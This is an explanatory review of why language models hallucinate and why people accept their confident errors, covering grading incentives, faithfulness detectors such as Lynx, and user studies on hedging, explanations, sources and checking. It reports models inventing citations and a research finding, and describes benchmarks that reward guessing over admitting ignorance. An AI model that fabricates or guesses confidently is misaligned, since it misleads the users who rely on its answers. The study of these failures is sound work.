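# Overreliance on AI answers: why users trust confident errors, and what hallucination detectors such as Patronus Lynx and user education can do

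## What hallucination and overreliance mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text in response to a request. Some of what these models write is false or unsupported by the material it should be based on, but it reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call such an output a hallucination. They use the term overreliance for when a person accepts an output that is wrong.

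A court brief from 2023 illustrates both hallucination and overreliance. Lawyers in New York filed it with citations to six cases that a language model had made up, even though looking up citations is routine legal work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the brief to show that even skilled professionals accept wrong output when it sounds plausible.

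Hallucination can also occur without overreliance. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper, and Claude wrote that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change, which did not look at memory and contained no such figure (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). Illingworth rejected the claim only because he had co-written the paper.

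### Why models produce confident errors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first shape those probabilities in pretraining, where they fit the model to a huge body of text so that it gives high probability to the kind of thing people write. In post-training they adjust the model with further examples and rewards, partly to reduce errors. The basic loop doesn't look up facts, so the model produces a wrong date by the same process as a right one, and in the same tone.

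In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining. Generating valid statements, they argue, is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. To make this exact they set up a sorting test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. The model counts as classifying an item "valid" if it gives that item a probability above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). They then prove that

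error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate in the sorting test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to the above-threshold statements and their probability in the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

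Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and seldom makes mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is absent from the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the other 364. The misclassification rate then approaches one half, and the bound puts the error rate close to one. A simpler estimate uses the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. It relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors are likely to involve birthdays that appear only in a single obituary, rather than well-known ones such as Einstein's.

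*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two results seem compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know". A model that may abstain can avoid falsehoods, though it becomes less useful. This doesn't explain why models abstain so rarely.

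Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages hallucination. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are favoring models that guess when they don't know the answer.

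The proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

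Like the benchmarks, human raters can reward a plausible fabrication more than an admission of ignorance. Developers often use people's preferences between answers as the reward in post-training, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The model may well still have a usable signal of its own uncertainty. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, though Kalai and colleagues note that the match may be weaker in post-trained models. In any case, the user doesn't see these probabilities in the answer.

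### Faithfulness and factuality

One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program first looks through a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, for passages relevant to the user's question. The software then adds the best passages to the model's prompt along with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model still writes its answer token by token. RAG helps with the obscure birthday if one of the documents contains it. But the search may find the wrong passage, the passage may be false, or the model may depart from it.

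Faithfulness and factuality are separate standards for judging an answer. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied document, whether or not the document is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is factual but unfaithful. The faithful answer is "Mars", even though it is false.

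Lynx, a hallucination detector that Patronus AI released in 2024, tests whether an answer is faithful to its source document, so by that standard "Mars" should pass and "Paris" should fail. This kind of detector can catch a model that strays from an accurate document, but it doesn't protect against errors in the document itself.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the word more broadly for fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. The narrow definition is useful to a developer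 who wants to know what to fix, but the broad one works better for studying users, since a reader cannot inspect the training data and ends up wrong about the Olympics either way.

### How often current models hallucinate

There is no single rate, and the published figures differ mostly because they count different things.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

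Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so Fable was wrong on about 12% of all questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which for Fable is roughly 57%. A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge, since the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

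These figures have changed quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%, and that the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. The rate for Google's leading models has since fallen from above 80% to 4%. The questions have also changed, so the comparison is rough, but the fall is far too large for the questions alone to explain.

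OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It counted the responses that contained any error and, separately, those that repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases are far higher than in ordinary use.

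Error rates depend as much on whether claims or whole responses are counted as on which questions are asked. The news site Aigazine reported that, by OpenAI's figures, 0.8% of claims from an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The rate for responses can be higher because a long answer makes many claims, and a major error in any of them counts against the whole answer.

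The best-known figures on faithfulness come from Vectara, a retrieval software company that keeps a public leaderboard of how consistently models stick to a supplied text. The leaderboard trails new releases. According to the website CodingFleet, a snapshot from May 2026 did not yet cover Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash on Vectara's newer set of test documents. An automated detector produces the leaderboard's rates, so its mistakes affect them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives the limits of such detectors as the motive for a newer leaderboard, which uses an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's output) supplied with human-labelled examples of hallucination.

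### Trust, reliance and automation bias

A hallucination causes harm when somebody acts on it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance, two words that people often use interchangeably. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because one has positive expectations of somebody or something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as pasting in the AI's code, filing the brief it wrote or taking the dose it recommends. Trust makes reliance more likely, but either can occur without the other. A programmer with a deadline may use code that she distrusts, and a careful reader may trust a chatbot but still check its sources. A survey in which people report less trust in AI is therefore weak evidence that they accept fewer wrong answers.

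Researchers studied deference to machines long before chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots and automated cockpit aids, coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching or judging for oneself. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a crew follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a crew misses a problem because no alert sounded. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures in using automation generally, misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Accepting a chatbot's invented citation is an error of commission, but accepting it because a hallucination detector did not flag it would be an error of omission.

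### Two tables

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes, shown here with invented numbers for 100 answers.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right (80)** | Appropriate reliance: 72 | Underreliance: 8 |
| **Answer is wrong (20)** | Overreliance: 12 | Appropriate reliance: 8 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts. This user accepted 12 of 20, or 60%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that a user rejects. This user rejected 8 of 80, or 10%.

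A detector faces the same kind of choice.

| | Detector passes | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is sound (80)** | Correct pass: 72 | False alarm: 8 |
| **Answer is hallucinated (20)** | Miss: 4 | Correct flag: 16 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 16 of 24, or 67%. A miss by the detector corresponds to overreliance by the user, and a false alarm corresponds to underreliance. The detector and the user each reject 8 sound answers, but the detector misses 4 bad ones while the user accepts 12.

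However, the rows of the two tables do not always match. A detector that tests faithfulness accepts "Mars" as a sound answer, although it is wrong for the user.

Now suppose a warning about AI errors makes the user more suspicious of every answer, so they accept only 6 of the 20 wrong answers and 48 of the 80 right ones. Overreliance has halved from 60% to 30%, but underreliance has risen from 10% to 40%, and correct decisions have dropped from 80 to 62. The user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones before the warning (90% against 60%), and they still do after it (60% against 30%).

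Telling right answers from wrong ones more accurately would widen that gap. A user who still accepted 72 right answers but only 6 wrong ones would have the same 30% overreliance rate, with a 60-point gap and 86 correct decisions. Counting only the accepted wrong answers would give the two users the same score.

Detectors can have the same problem. One that flags every answer has a recall of 100% but, on these 100 answers, a precision of only 20%, so evaluators report both or use a measure of discrimination such as AUROC. General suspicion can still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than discarding a right one, as in a court filing. For a user who asks a chatbot fifty small questions a day, losing 40% of the good answers is a serious drawback.

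## Why confident wrong answers are believed

A user who cannot look up every answer has to go by what is on the screen. A feature of the text, such as good grammar or a confident tone, helps only if it comes with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the help:

odds of being right after seeing the feature = odds before × (share of right answers that have it ÷ share of wrong answers that have it)

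Readers go wrong when they treat a feature of an answer as evidence that it is right, even though the feature is about as common in wrong answers. In the invented set of 100 answers above, 80 were right and 20 wrong, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones are well written, the odds for a well-written answer are still 4 to 1. Hedging is more informative if the model hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. The odds are then 4 to 5 for a hedged answer and about 7 to 1 for an unhedged one.

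### Fluency

When a person writes clearly about a subject, that is some evidence that they understand it. Somebody who hasn't understood a contract will usually struggle to write two well-organised pages about it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) describe this using Wojtowicz and DeDeo's term "mental proofs", which means behaviour that lets others judge what a person understands or intends. A language model can write clear, well-organised prose whether or not the content is sound. Because it writes wrong dates by the same process as right ones, its wrong answers should be about as fluent as its right ones, so fluency should be little evidence that an answer is correct.

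People are more likely to believe a statement that is easier to read, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant to its truth, such as the colour of the text. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. People judged the easier statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones true at about chance level.

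Precise detail may also make wrong answers more believable. Illingworth discusses the invented claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% and remarks that a figure like that makes a sentence feel checked. This is one reader's impression, but if others share it, exact numbers could mislead them, because a model can make up an exact number as easily as a vague one.

Findings on chatbot tone are mixed. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made users agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a more conversational bot more, even when it gave them misinformation. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot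 made them less susceptible to hallucinations. Politeness differs from warmth, and polite phrasing may be more tentative.

### Stated certainty

In the experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the share of people who relied on an answer ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
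| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between 88% and 96% would then be two people, so only the broad pattern deserves much weight. The most informative row is probably "I would answer it's", which two thirds of people relied on even though it expresses no particular certainty. People apparently don't need a model to sound sure before they believe it, as long as it doesn't sound unsure.

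This sensitivity to wording helps people only if models hedge mainly when they are wrong. The models of the time did not. When the researchers prompted them to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident responses were wrong. Current models make far fewer factual errors, but the same condition applies to their hedges.

The percentages in the table measure how people respond to a phrase, not how many errors they accept. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring accepted errors. In its preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. Some of the responses hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and others impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). The first-person hedge lowered people's confidence in the system, made them agree with it less often and raised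 their own accuracy. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer errors, though they still accepted some.

The impersonal hedge had weaker effects in the same direction, and they were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that "it's not clear", unlike "I'm not sure", can sound like a remark about the state of medicine rather than about the answer. But a significant effect and a non-significant one may differ by very little, so this is modest evidence that the first-person hedge works better.

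### Length and explanation

Chatbots usually add reasons and background to their answers, and readers might hope to use these to judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the psychologist Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how well that works. They showed people questions along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer.

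Their yardstick was expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the estimates into groups by stated confidence. In each group *b* they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If readers report 90% confidence in a group of answers and 60% are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. Readers whose confidence matches accuracy in every group have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

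The expected calibration error was much lower for the models' confidence than for the readers' estimates, across models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On multiple-choice questions the models were overconfident, and the readers' errors also came mainly from overconfidence. Readers often gave high estimates for questions on which the models did poorly. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their accuracy, most of which was missing from their written answers.

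Longer explanations made this worse by raising readers' confidence even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the same hedge to every answer would not have helped them tell the two apart, because it would not have shown which answers to doubt.

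Steyvers and colleagues asked people for estimates. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied what people did with an answer. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not these describe how the model arrived at it.

Researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, or whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. One participant said that more explanation would make the answer easier to rely on. Another trusted ChatGPT less after it answered simple questions inconsistently.

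The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They fixed Theta's responses in advance so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Every participant saw more than one kind of response.

Explanations made users rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas the general warning described earlier made them reject more of both. Neither effect helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

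The exception was wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, as three of the 12 did. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. But the contradictions arose naturally in the models' text, so these three explanations and their questions may have differed from the other nine in ways unrelated to consistency. The result is therefore only suggestive.

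A theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Welzel and Vincent summarise, may account for why explanations so often fail to expose errors. In this theory, people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves, so an explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes checking easy. One question in the 16-person study was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a board if the number doubles with each square. A reader can check a worked solution line by line. But an explanation of Colorado's rainwater law is mostly further claims about Colorado law, and a reader who didn't know the answer won't know those either.

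### Cited sources

Clickable sources increased Theta users' reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. In the terms of the earlier tables, sources widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which explanations in general did not reliably do.

Kim and colleagues had thought that sources could either reduce or increase acceptance of wrong answers. Readers may open a link and find that the page says something else, or they may take the link as a sign of quality without opening it. An earlier experiment on AI search had found that people rarely clicked the links. Sources also made participants more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, as did explanations. A feature such as source links can therefore increase people's confidence while reducing the number of errors they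 accept.

The benefit depends on the link leading to a real and relevant page. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT made up its sources. The six cases cited in the New York court brief were also invented, and a reader who didn't look them up would have seen only more fluent text.

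### Wrong advice on hard film questions

The features above affect how much people believe an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to study the effect of having an answer available at all, compared with having none.

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose it partly because it got these details wrong almost every time, so that the results could not be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool.

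In the first experiment (314 people), some participants could send each question to the live model. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those with it 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment (310 people) used stored answers from the first, three per question, and showed one at random to anyone who asked. This time, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and those with it 3%.

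In the other three experiments, half of the participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The results of Study 3, with 843 people, are typical. The "wrong" column is 100% minus the other two.

| Study 3 | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, no money | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
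| No AI, money | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, money | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Across Studies 2 to 4, participants who had no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it. The 9.2% is close to what they would have scored by copying every suggestion, about 11% on average, because two of the 18 stored answers would have counted as correct (a green turtle and a mostly white uniform).

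The 812 participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, mean confidence was 29.6 and accuracy was 27.6%. On average, these people had a fair idea of how little they knew, although a confidence rating isn't strictly a probability. With AI, mean confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10.0%.

Financial incentives helped a little in Study 3. They reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised their accuracy. But the table's figures imply that, under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without AI and nothing for declining every question.

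The payment rule is one Kalai and colleagues propose for grading language models. The confidence threshold is set at one half, so participants earn more on average by answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, participants who had both AI and a financial incentive reported a mean confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate, answering was usually the better choice. This suggests that they gave wrong answers because they believed them, and that carelessness was at most part of the cause.

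Study 4 (853 people) showed that people can adopt wrong answers they didn't seek out. The advice appeared automatically, much as an AI summary appears above search results. Without money at stake, participants who saw the advice declined to answer only 1% of the time, and only 7% of their answers were right. Participants who didn't see it declined 35% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their results fit this but cannot establish it, because the study did not test clumsily worded advice or give anyone the same wrong answers from a person or a search page. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once they had an answer in front of them, or lost the feeling of doubt that would have made them pause.

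The film study also contrasts its results with older research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. In many of those experiments, though, people commit to their own estimate before they hear the advice. The film participants could see the suggestion before they had settled on an answer, and many had little of their own to weigh against it.

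The scoring may account for some of the drop in accuracy. For Monica's vehicle, "a car" counted as correct, so a participant without AI could earn the point with a vague guess, while one who copied the more specific "Fiat 500" from the AI lost it. Guesses that a turtle was green or that a pet was a cat were also correct. The scoring can't explain the rise in confidence or the near disappearance of "I don't know", but it means that the difference between 27.5% and 9.2% somewhat overstates the harm.

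### Liking, trust and accepted errors

In many chatbot studies, people rate how credible, helpful or pleasant they found an answer. An experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that these ratings are a poor substitute for counting the errors people accept.

In one study, 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. In two of each person's three scenarios, the assistant's response broke one of the stated requirements. The smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, and a clarifying question asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed response could respect that preference and still miss the deadline.

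People who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the responses, and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so anyone measuring only trust or satisfaction would have missed the problem. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the responses matched people's preferences better. It was not reasonable to accept responses that broke requirements, and people did this more often when the error was in a part of the decision the questions had addressed.

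The studies in this section differ a good deal in how close they come to measuring overreliance.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Accepted errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | Opening phrase | Willingness to rely | No |
| *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* | Wording and length of explanations | Estimated chance that the answer is right | Indirectly |
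| Kim and colleagues (2024) | Hedges | Agreement, accuracy, trust | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Explanations and sources | Reliance on right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to mostly wrong advice | Accuracy, declined answers, confidence | Yes, but hardly any right advice |
| Zheng and colleagues | Clarifying questions | Unchanged acceptance, satisfaction, trust | Yes |
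| Welzel and Vincent | Access to accurate suggestions | Similarity of people's writing to the AI's | No |

Of these, the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues is the most informative because it tracks responses to right and wrong answers separately. The film experiments show how far people will follow bad advice, but not whether the same people would have followed good advice any more readily.

### Whether hard questions exaggerate the effect

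People who know nothing about a subject can't recognise a wrong answer from its content, and most of these experiments used questions that participants could rarely answer alone. The film questions are an extreme case, because from the second experiment on, the participants lived in the United States and two of the six questions were about Italian films that few of them are likely to have seen. People would probably copy less in their own field. Illingworth, for example, spotted the invented finding in his own paper at once.

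People also accept errors on tasks they could solve themselves. In the experiment on clarifying questions, participants could find the flaw without outside knowledge by comparing the response with the brief. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement, and just one identified a factual error that contradicted the linked source. Yet in the main study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

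Shaw and Nave (2026), whose work Marcoccia and colleagues discuss, found something similar with short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but can be solved with a little thought. They secretly varied whether the AI gave the right answer. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Paying people for accuracy did not remove this pattern, and neither did time pressure.

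The film experiments weakly suggest the same thing, since participants with AI scored below those without it. Allowing for the lenient scoring, some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. So hard questions don't cause the effect, though they probably make it larger.

### When following the model is reasonable

Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, the user alone would be right with probability *q*, and the user cannot tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If *p* is greater than *q*, the user is more accurate accepting every answer than ignoring the model.

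For the film questions, *q* was about 0.28. With Step 3.5 Flash's stored answers, *p* was about 0.11, so following them was a mistake. But Marcoccia and colleagues also put the six questions to stronger models in July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the experiment's answer key, so anyone who copied either would have scored 83%. Six questions are too few to measure a model's accuracy. Still, the participants did not know which model they were using, and those who had found chatbots reliable had some reason for a confidence of 76. Marcoccia and colleagues grant that following AI advice is usually rational, and say nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

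The harm an error would do matters as well. If a right answer brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one does harm *H*, accepting an answer is better than discarding it only when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). On the benchmark figures given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of questions and wrong on about 12%, so about 87% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. At that rate, accepting an unchecked answer is better as long as an error does less than about 6.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A film quiz at home easily meets that condition. If an invented citation does fifty times as much harm to a lawyer as a real one does good, the lawyer needs *p* to be above 98%.

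These averages hide large differences between questions. Models are much more likely to be wrong about obscure facts, such as a birthday given in a single obituary, than about famous ones. The obscurity of a question may be a better guide to whether the answer is right than anything in the answer's wording. *q* also tends to be low on obscure questions, so users have the least knowledge to check the answer against when the model is most likely to be wrong.

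## When users check an answer and when they do not

A user who cannot judge an answer from its content can still look it up. That takes time, and it pays only if it is likely enough to catch an error that matters. Suppose the answer is right with probability *p*, an accepted error does harm *H*, and a check exposes an error with probability *r*. Leaving aside the chance that a check makes the user reject a right answer, a check that costs *C* is worth making when

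(1 − *p*) × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes, worth $25, to look up a citation, and faces a $5,000 fine for citing a case that doesn't exist. If looking it up always exposes an invented case, the lawyer should check when more than one in 200 of the model's citations are invented.

Users must rely on their own estimate of *p*, and modest errors in it matter a good deal. A user who thinks 95% of answers are right when only 80% are expects 5 errors in 100 instead of 20, and so underestimates the value of checking by a factor of four. Doubt also does not always lead to a check. Analysis Group (2026) describes a review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey, who distinguish being skeptical of an answer, verifying it and using it, and find that researchers often confuse the three. A user may doubt an answer but use it anyway because checking is too much trouble,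 or may check every answer out of habit.

### What people say about checking

Surveys suggest that most people don't regularly check AI answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. But most people in the experiment on clarifying questions said they checked often. Self-reports evidently depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

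Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, nearly all from German-speaking countries. Most participants (82%) knew that language models hallucinate, and 68% believed they had seen it happen. Still, 49% said their trust had not changed as a result.

About one in nine participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave 70–80% for answers that had to be correct. The stakes affect *H* but not *p*, because an answer is just as likely to be right however much depends on it. Still, the participant's rule sensibly leads to more checking when an error would do more harm.

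### Checking with a search engine at hand

Yazan and colleagues recorded how people checked chatbot answers rather than relying on self-reports. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and made three of each person's six answers wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

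Even with all these sources available, participants' answers depended heavily on the chatbot's. Their odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 7.8 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This ratio is *e* raised to the power of 2.06, the coefficient from a logistic regression. It combines the help from right answers with the harm from wrong ones. Everyone in the study saw a chatbot's answer, so the results don't show how well people would have done with a search engine alone.

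Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Participants were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (coefficient 0.02, p = .92). By the usual conversion for this kind of model, stable differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the measured predictors don't explain, and differences between questions account for none.

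Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends on the user more than on the answer. This looks like habit, but the inequality above would also predict it. Every question paid the same, so a person who can't tell which answers are doubtful has the same reason to check each one, and should check all six or none. The study didn't vary the stakes, so it doesn't show whether the 63 would have looked up the dose of a medicine.

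When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they had checked under certain conditions, about twice as many as the 54 who did so in the logs. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the log count excludes visits to other AI tools, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about surveys.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether people checked. A person whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 93% lower odds of opening an ordinary web page. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the six questions. Those who had looked up the answers could have seen the chatbot get several wrong, so low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause.

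The study probably overstates how often people check answers in daily life. The search button was a constant reminder to check, and most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

### What the checks achieved

The regressions also show which factors were associated with accepting the chatbot's answer. In the table, a figure above 1 means higher odds of choosing that answer, and one below 1 means lower odds. Every row except the first gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

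| | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone instead of neutral | 2.1 (p = .030) | 1.9 (p = .057) |
| More trust in chatbots | 2.0 (p < .001) | 1.7 (p = .005) |
| More familiar with the topic | 1.5 (p = .008) | 1.4 (p = .037) |
| Question seems harder for a chatbot | 0.15 (p < .001) | 0.21 (p < .001) |
| More AI pages opened | 0.85 (p = .37) | 1.7 (p = .019) |
| More ordinary web pages opened | 1.1 (p = .50) | 0.87 (p = .43) |

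In each of the top four rows, acceptance of right and wrong answers moves in the same direction. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its right answers, which is underreliance.

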